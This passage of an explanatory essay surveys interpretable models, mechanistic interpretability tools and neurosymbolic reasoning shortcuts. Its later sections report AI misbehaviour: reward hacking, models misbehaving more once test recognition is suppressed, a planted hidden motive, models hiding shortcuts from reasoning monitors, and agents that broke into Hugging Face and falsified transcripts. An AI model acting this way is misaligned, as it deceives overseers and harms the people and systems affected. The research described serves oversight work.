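Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. The asthma pattern helps a model score well on such a test. Cooper and colleagues had a related problem in 2005 when they estimated what their best network could save. It would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, whereas doctors had sent 280, and five patients in each group had dire outcomes. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, which could be a fatal mistake for patients like those with asthma.

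The story is only a partial victory for readable rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the AAAS, Caruana explains that the data contained similar misleading patterns for patients with chest pain and heart disease. The rule learner produced no rules about these, so nobody noticed them. He believes the networks had also learned them. Reading one model can reveal a fault in the data that affects another model too, but it doesn't guarantee that the other model has no further faults.

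### A readable model for the same patients

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients of the 1997 study with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable. Their version also allowed a few contributions from pairs of variables:

score = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The computer fits each function f to the data, and a doctor can look at the result as a curve or a coloured grid. The model had 46 single terms and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its score is the logarithm of the odds of dying.

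For an 86-year-old with a temperature of 42°C, the score starts at a baseline of about −2.2, a risk of 10%. The age curve adds about 0.35 and the temperature curve about 1, so if everything else is average the score is −0.85, a risk of 30%. If the patient also has asthma and that term contributes −0.3 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 24%. A doctor who sees the asthma term can delete it, which puts the risk back at 30%, or replace it with a positive number. But the doctor can't get that number from the data, which don't show what happens to asthma patients who stay at home.

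The readable model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the readable model roughly matched them. In the readable model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, a pattern the original team had missed.

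Whether such a term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get.

The researchers then tried a harder problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables. The additive model's AUC of 0.783 equalled that of the best opaque method they tested. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, so instead of examining all of it, the researchers looked at individual patients, for whom often fewer than 100 terms mattered. Anyone checking the whole model would still have to inspect thousands of terms.

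### Three rules for predicting arrest

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin generalises from cases like this. She calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be less readable. She argues that when data consist of meaningful variables and have been prepared properly, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules and found one that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

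- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between tests.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but for these data it took less than a minute.

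The example is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. COMPAS and the rules are also both wrong about a third of the time, so the data may contain too little information for a more complicated model to do better. Readability did not make the rules fair, since they wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did.

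Rudin also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model did just as well and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, they found errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did.

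She also gives a reason to expect readable models in many fields. Many models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and the larger and more varied that group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. A search is therefore worthwhile, though it may fail. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows that requiring a readable model can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy when the true pattern is simple, and it can keep a model from fitting noise. But if the pattern is too complicated for any model of the permitted form, more data will not close the gap.

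Recent comparisons partly support both Rudin and her critics. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where many variables interact but remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data. Large collections of decision trees generally beat neural networks on such tables. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a network-based model that outperformed standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested. Its designers present it as readable too, so it counts against the older readable methods more than against Rudin's main claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that additive models were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. In the household income survey described earlier, 500 trees explained twice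 as much of the variation as a single small tree, so a table of named variables does not guarantee that a simple model will do as well as a complex one.

Rudin blames incentives and training for the continued use of opaque models in many tasks where she thinks readable ones would do as well. A company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Readable models take more expert time to build, and researchers learn deep learning instead. She also thinks people had come to accept the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability without evidence. A 2016 funding call from DARPA, the US defence research agency, included a graph of this trade-off with no data behind it. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how well readable models do, which would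 provide the evidence this dispute lacks.

### Speech and translation

Rudin's argument is weakest where nobody can give the computer meaningful variables. Speech is the oldest example. Between 1971 and 1976, DARPA paid several groups to build programs that could understand spoken sentences using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the project reported that Carnegie Mellon's program, Harpy, understood 95% of its test sentences. HWIM, built by the company BBN, relied on separate components for different kinds of linguistic knowledge and understood 44%.

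Harpy's designers compiled its knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into one large network of possible sounds, and the program searched for the path that best fitted the recording. But the comparison with HWIM was uneven, because HWIM's grammar allowed far more words at each point in a sentence. Harpy's knowledge was also largely hand-written, so its success is better evidence for simple, thorough search than for learning.

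In the 1980s, Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built SPHINX, a statistical speech recogniser that learned the probabilities of sounds from recordings. With a restrictive grammar and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it recognised 96% of words from speakers who were not in its training recordings. Its parts still represented pieces of speech sounds, so a phonetician could say what many of them were for. Neural networks then took over matching sounds to those parts. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a deep network cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The system it improved on was already statistical, so the gain came from replacing a partly readable component, not from abandoning logic.

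The record for translation is closer than people tend to remember. Systran, a rule-based system, had decades of work behind it when IBM's Candide challenged it with probabilities learned from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Adam Berger and colleagues at IBM published the scores from ARPA's 1993 test of translation from French:

| | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | 0.540 | 0.743 |
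| Candide (statistics) | 0.580 | 0.670 |

Candide wrote slightly better English, but Systran preserved more of the meaning. By 2005, Google's statistical system appeared far ahead of Systran. In a US government test of translation from Arabic, it scored 0.51 on BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human versions, while Systran scored 0.11. But BLEU exaggerated the difference. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that it could rate Systran well below statistical systems even when human judges did not. This supports the complaint that benchmarks steered the field. In 2016, however, Google reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors in its neural translations than in those from its statistical system.

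It is hard to attribute the whole move away from logic-based AI to fashion. Rule-based translation had a long head start and paying customers, but systems that learned from data still replaced it. The history of speech recognition and translation is the best evidence that people could not have written a readable system by hand to do the same work, though it doesn't prove that such a system is impossible.

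### Where readable methods survived

Rules and point scores stayed in use where the inputs were named variables and someone was accountable for the result. Tax software applies written rules, and hospital systems use them to warn of dangerous drug combinations. Apertium, a rule-based translation project, serves languages with too little text to train a translation model.

Pneumonia care provides an example of a transparent system. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to derive a score that adds up points for age, other illnesses and abnormal test results, and checked it on another 38,039 patients. In a further study, seven of the 1,575 patients in the three lowest risk classes died. According to *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*, most major international guidelines still recommend combining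 a severity score with a doctor's judgement.

People can also write rules for some kinds of text. Chapman and Haug (1999), in *Comparing expert systems for identifying chest x-ray reports that support pneumonia*, tested two systems built from expert knowledge and two that learned from data. All four did about as well as a physician. But the systems worked from a radiologist's report, so the radiologist had already read the X-ray, which nobody knew how to write rules for.

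### Programs written by language models

The main obstacle to readable systems may have been labour. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took a team of specialists about four years to build. Since 2023 some people working on AI safety have proposed having language models do this work by writing ordinary, readable programs that would then replace the models. Such a program might be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate than the model it replaced.

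Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, shows that this can work. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One result helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

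−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The formula ranks machine A above machine B, where the job would leave 2 processors with 36 gigabytes of memory, much of which might go to waste. An engineer can see that the last two terms produce this ranking, since their sum is smallest when c equals m. DeepMind reported that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. The company chose it over a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers could understand, debug and predict it. But nobody could have worked out the 0.7% figure from the formula alone, without simulation and use.

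One line of arithmetic is easy to read, but it is much less clear what happens as programs grow. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how sixteen copies of a Claude model, working in parallel, wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, but towards the end of the project, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. DEC's engineers had the same trouble with XCON, which had about a sixteenth as many rules as the compiler had lines.

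Commercial software shows signs of a similar problem. Programmers reorganise code largely to keep it understandable, but GitClear, a company that analyses code, found that lines moved during reorganisation fell from about 25% of all changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2024, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. GitClear did not separate AI-written code from the rest, so the link to AI is only a guess based on the timing. Language models might be good at tidying up code if people asked and paid for it, and they can attach machine-checked proofs to some of what they write.

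A readable program for recognising faces may not be possible. If it isn't, a complete, readable account of how a neural network recognises faces isn't possible either, because people could run such an account as a program. Anyone who hopes to read everything inside a network must therefore share some of the optimism of people who hope to replace it with a readable program. But a readable program could be possible even if the network can't be fully read, since the program might use a quite different method.

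### A fair comparison

Most of the evidence so far compares systems built with very different amounts of money, data and effort. A better experiment would give two teams the same task, data and budget, with the budget covering the cost of any language models they use. One team would have to deliver a system that people can read, and the other could deliver anything. Pneumonia triage and translation would both be good tasks for this, and the team building the readable system would probably struggle with translation.

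Besides measuring accuracy, the organisers would give outsiders a fixed time to study each system and then ask them to predict its output on new cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. They could also plant a few errors like the asthma rule and count how many the outsiders find. The organisers would need test patients who were treated differently from those in the training data, because on the original hospitals' records, a system that sends people with asthma home would look more accurate than one that doesn't.

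## How much can be read inside trained networks now

AI gave up less transparency than its critics fear if people can find readable structure in a network after training it. In the small loan network they can, by combining the outputs of units A and B. As long as both units are on,

debt ratio = 0.23A + 0.36B + 0.21

missed payment = 0.49A − 0.66B + 0.16

For Ana, A is 0.6 and B is 0.7, so the formulas give a debt ratio of 0.60 and a missed-payment value of about 0, both correct. Rewriting the network's output in these terms gives

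output = 2.1 × missed payment + 1.6 × debt ratio − 0.88

Checking the cases where a unit is off as well shows that the network refuses everyone who missed a payment and everyone whose debts exceed 55% of income. This is the bank's old policy with a slightly higher debt limit. Ana, whose debts are 60% of her income, now has a reason for her refusal that she could contest.

Interpretability researchers attempt something similar for networks with billions of weights, which are too large for anyone to analyze algebraically. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as splitting a network into parts, working out what each part does, and testing whether that description is right.

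### Directions that stand for concepts

Researchers call a combination such as 0.23A + 0.36B a *direction* because, if we plot the units' outputs, or activations, as coordinates, the debt ratio rises as we move in one direction across the graph.

Researchers can build a detector for a known concept, called a probe, by collecting examples with and without the concept and fitting a weighted sum of the network's internal activations that separates them. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a shortcut instead of doing it. Goodfire's researchers built probes to detect it.

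A probe can fail outside the conditions it was made for. For an applicant who missed a payment and has a debt ratio of 0.2, unit B is off and unit A is 0.9, so the formula above gives a debt ratio of 0.42, more than double the true figure. A reader could not tell from the formula that this result is wrong.

It is harder to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Large networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each set of activations h as a sum of directions from a very long list:

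h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps almost all the f's at zero, so only a few features account for the network's activity at any one moment. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a list of 16 million features for GPT-4, a 2023 language model.

A team of people could not name 16 million features, so researchers use language models to do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses a language model to write an explanation of each feature, and offers ways to score the explanations. One way is to test whether a model given only the explanation can pick out new texts that activate the feature.

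The sum only approximates the activations. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with this approximation, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the list was missing much of what made GPT-4 good.

Another method, the *Jacobian lens*, reads out concepts partway through the calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly. For Ana, the table contains just 1.4 for unit A and −0.8 for unit B. In a language model, the table differs from one position in a text to the next, so the lens uses an average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt this average. Their improved version mostly ignores the groups of activations that give poor readouts, then removes spurious words. It picks up intermediate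 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but users have to trust that the filtering removed only noise.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features show what is active inside a network, but not how it leads to an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The method works roughly like this:

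1. Replace parts of the network with a stand-in that does nearly the same calculation using features, and add a correction for whatever the stand-in gets wrong.
2. Run the sentence and note which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. Drop the weak links and draw a diagram of the rest.
5. Change some features in the original network and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

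The diagram showed the model going from Dallas to Texas, then combining Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Without this test, the diagram might have been only a plausible story. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even those accounts left out part of the calculation.

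Researchers can also change a network's internals to answer a safety question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal directions associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had apparently depended in part on recognising the test.

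### Translating activity into text

It takes a trained researcher to interpret lists of features and diagrams. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces ordinary English instead. It uses three copies of the same language model:

- The *target* stays unchanged, and the researchers record its activations.
- The *verbalizer* turns one set of activations into a short text.
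- The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals, so a text counts as good if it gives the reconstructor enough information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not directly reward texts for being readable or true. But they found that the texts became more informative during training in all three of the Claude models they tried.

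The best test of the method is a game in which the researchers know the right answer. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An AI agent acted as the auditor and had to find the motive behind these habits. Earlier tools had helped auditors find the motive by leading them to the training data that caused the habits, but this auditor could not see that data.

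With the translations, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Even with the translations, then, it failed in at least 85% of attempts, although the model did have a motive to find.

With a real model, nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and we run an audit that would detect one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46% (0.425/0.925). Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), makes the same point. He is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model has harmful aims, "but failure to do so tells us little."

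Anthropic also used the translations to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it. It found them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The low rate in conversations shows that the verbalizer doesn't report these signs indiscriminately. But coding problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, and the verbalizer may partly be reacting to text that looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by independent methods because of problems like this.

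Some translations are false. In one case, the verbalizer attributed the quotation "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but a claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many translations and give less weight to any single statement.

### Giving up on the complete account

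In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced a change in the interpretability team's priorities (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

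A complete account of what happens inside a trained network has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. Tools that do this have become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. In May, Anthropic said its translation method required too much computation for large-scale monitoring of models in training, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations. The team still does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

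Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

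Both teams are among the best placed to produce a complete account, and both decided that their time was better spent on partial ones, though neither concluded that a complete account is impossible. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that interpretability would make networks as open to inspection as a rule base.

### Written reasoning as a partial trace

Most current language models write out reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier steps when it produces later ones. But the model also does a great deal of calculation between one word and the next, which may not appear in the text.

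A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the finding is weaker evidence about the reasoning a model writes while solving a problem.

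Better evidence comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but solution features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

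In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Anyone judging the first run by the text alone would have thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the first run, though, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so the text was still worth reading.

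An incident in July 2026 shows the value and limits of reading a model's written reasoning. AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. Outside investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR, one of the two groups involved, found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity.

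A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its calculation without writing it out.

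### Beside MYCIN's record

| | MYCIN | A large language model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Every rule, but seldom the reason for it | Many internal directions, with approximate labels, and a large part that nobody has labelled |
| Traceable | A complete record of goals and rules | A complete record only as arithmetic. Diagrams, translations and written reasoning are partial and can be wrong |
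| Predictable | A patient reader could work through a case by hand | Mostly by testing, with monitors to catch some problems as they happen |

MYCIN does better in every row, though it did far less than a language model. The middle row matters most for an investigation. MYCIN's trace was true by construction but explained little. A translation of a language model's activity can suggest why the model acted as it did, which is what people usually want to know, but they need other evidence before they can rely on it.

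### Whether the gap is closing

Optimists can point to how quickly the tools have improved. Within a few years, researchers went from listing features in GPT-4 to producing English that a newcomer can read, and Anthropic now uses such tools in its monitoring. If Goodfire's signal for reward hacking also works in other models, probes could catch some of the shortcuts that go unmentioned in a model's output. Henry writes that the model in the Hugging Face incident looked unreadable because nobody had read it.

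That seems too hopeful about this case, as Henry partly concedes. He quotes the Google DeepMind team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working for a long time in complicated settings. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Sceptics can add that a translation comes from a neural network as opaque as the one it describes.

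The optimists have the stronger case on finding faults, because researchers have discovered things inside models that their outputs did not reveal. But critics of neural networks wanted assurance that a system will never do a certain thing, and so far the sceptics are right that the tools cannot provide it. Nanda doubts that any current line of research, including his own, will provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. Repeating the auditing game on each new generation of models would help show whether the tools are catching up. If auditors still find the planted motive only 12% to 15% of the time in much larger models, the tools will have just kept pace with the models.

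## Whether combining networks with symbolic reasoning restores what was lost

People may not need to read a whole neural network if it only supplies facts and readable rules decide what to do with them. In the hospital's drug dispenser, a network could read the nurses' handwriting and fill in the allergy boxes, while the five clauses still controlled the drawer. A reviewer could still check the clauses and prove that they never release a drug when the box contains "allergic".

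Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit rules or reasoning. The strongest argument for them is that the network can learn tasks nobody can write good rules for, such as reading handwriting, while a hospital can write down its allergy policy instead of having the network infer it from examples. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can reuse the network's concepts in new tasks and trace each decision back to them. These two benefits depend on the network using each concept as its name suggests, which training often fails to ensure.

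### Where the rules go

Some designers use the rules only during training. When the network's outputs break a rule, the training process adds a penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The finished network runs without the rules, so its outputs tend to follow them but are not guaranteed to.

Others make the network part of a logic program. *DeepProbLog* (2018) presents a programming language for this, and its first example is a program that adds two handwritten digits. The network estimates which digit each image shows, and a rule adds the two digits. A program for longer numbers uses the network in the same way and changes only the rule. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) points out that a standard classifier cannot use the definition of addition, so it would have to learn sums from examples.

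In a third design, a language model translates a problem into code or logical formulas, and an interpreter or solver computes the answer from them.

### One dashcam image

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues trace an image through a simplified driving system. The network looks at a picture from a dashboard camera and gives a probability of 0.9 that it shows a red light, 0.2 that it shows a pedestrian and 0.1 that it shows a green light. The logic program contains one rule, which is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise go. The green light does not appear in the rule, so it makes no difference. If the program treats the other two as independent, it can multiply their probabilities:

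| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the car stops. A designer who used the rule only in training would instead convert the 0.92 into a penalty of −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08, which falls to 0 as the probability of the right answer approaches 1.

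Other systems use fuzzy logic, which treats the network's outputs as degrees of truth instead of probabilities. This can be faster, but sentences that mean the same thing in ordinary logic may get different scores. With one common formula for "or", if "red light" scores 0.9, then "red light or red light" scores 0.99.

The logic program guarantees that its decision follows from the symbols, but the decision is right for the actual road only if the network assigned the symbols correctly. The guarantee also doesn't rule out unsafe decisions when the network is unsure. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.4 and that of a red light is 0.1, "go" gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a program that picks the likelier answer drives on despite a 40% chance of a pedestrian. No row of the table breaks the rule, so the designer would have to add a stricter threshold to prevent this.

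### Mistaking pedestrians for red lights

People usually train such a system by supplying only the right decision for each image, because labeling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. Suppose the network learns to classify pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. An ambulance company then reuses the network with an emergency rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

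| On the road | Network reports | Decision under the everyday rule | Correct decision in an emergency | Ambulance's decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The network never causes a wrong decision under the everyday rule, but in an emergency it sends the ambulance towards a pedestrian. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a *reasoning shortcut*, a solution that fits the training data as well as possible although its concepts do not match the real ones.

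The swap also makes the system's explanations wrong and proofs about it misleading. If the car stops for a pedestrian, it records a red light as the reason. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when Pedestrian is true, but Pedestrian here means a red light. Early AI programmers sometimes gave symbols misleading names, and here training creates the same mismatch without anyone choosing it.

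Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give a formula for counting shortcuts. It is based on the number of ways to match real situations to reports so that the decision is always right. In the driving example, the network must report an empty road correctly, but it can report each of the other three situations as any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More images would not remove any of these shortcuts, because the count already covers every possible situation.

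Training on the emergency rule as well would leave only four solutions. The network would have to report every pedestrian, and it would have to report a red light correctly when there is no pedestrian, since the two rules then give different decisions. It could still be wrong about the light when there is a pedestrian, because neither decision then depends on it.

### How often networks take shortcuts

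In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three designs: a logic program, a training penalty and a system based on fuzzy logic. The first task was to take three yes-or-no values and determine whether the number of "yes" values was odd. The training data included every combination. The researchers trained each design until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers, and all of these models had taken a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the models took shortcuts, depending on the design.

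The shortcuts disappeared from both tasks when the researchers made each concept depend on only one part of the input. This is easy for digits, because the same network can read each image separately. The restriction would also leave only the correct solution in the driving example, but it is much harder to impose on a street scene, where nobody has separated the pedestrians from the traffic lights in advance.

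A harder test kept this restriction but trained the models on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with both digits even or both odd. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and take account of both missed cases and false alarms:

| Design | Sums | Digits | Digits, with two remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | 85.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Training penalty | 99.3 | 0.2 | 41.5 |
| Fuzzy logic | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

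The remedies were labels for some of the digits and a second penalty that pushed the network to use all ten digits equally often. Neither was reliable alone. In a separate experiment, models that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored above 98 on the digits, while models that learned only to add scored about zero. A second task rules out concepts that work only for the first, which is also why the emergency rule helps.

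The researchers also used real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They chose the logic program because it guarantees that the actions obey the safety rules. It scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A company that compared the two versions only on their actions would therefore choose the one with the lower concept score.

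### Checking the rules and labelling examples

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts before training begins. Their program takes the rules and the intended meaning of each network output, then searches for other meanings that also satisfy the rules. If there are none, the rules allow only the intended meanings. In the worst case this is as hard as checking a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision, but it took about half a second or less on all eight benchmark tasks.

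The program found alternatives in all eight tasks. In two of them, it found none once the researchers required every output to have a different meaning. For both driving tasks, it reached the limit of 10,000 alternatives that the researchers had set. They had described each of these tasks with no more than eight invented examples, so a full training set would probably rule out some of the alternatives.

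Takemura and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The number puzzles needed one or two of these fixes. One driving task needed 21 for its 21 outputs, so the rules had placed almost no constraint on what the outputs meant. Neither of their repair methods worked on the other driving task.

The everyday driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so a network can swap the two and still satisfy it. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studies such symmetries so that researchers can treat shortcuts that differ only by a swap as a single failure. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that how well designers can prevent shortcuts also depends on how they connect the rules to the network.

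A few labelled examples can help a system read symbols much more accurately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was given one labelled image of each digit. If the digits in two images add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and the system favours the pair whose labelled images look most like the two it was given. It read 96% of digits correctly in the even-and-odd task, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labels. On small Sudoku boards, it read 99% correctly and the earlier method read 32%, although the earlier method had judged 76% of the boards correctly.

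Most of that gain comes from the labels, not the new method, since another system with one labelled example per digit had already reached 85% and 99%. Galván-López and colleagues leave real driving scenes to future work, and a single picture is a much poorer guide to how pedestrians can look than to how the digit 7 can look.

Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that nobody can yet effectively prevent shortcuts without a lot of labelling. Designers may still be able to warn people about them. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes a method called BEARS, which trains several networks and pushes them to differ. Where the rules leave a concept unsettled, the networks can disagree, and this disagreement shows that the concept is uncertain.

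### Grades of assurance

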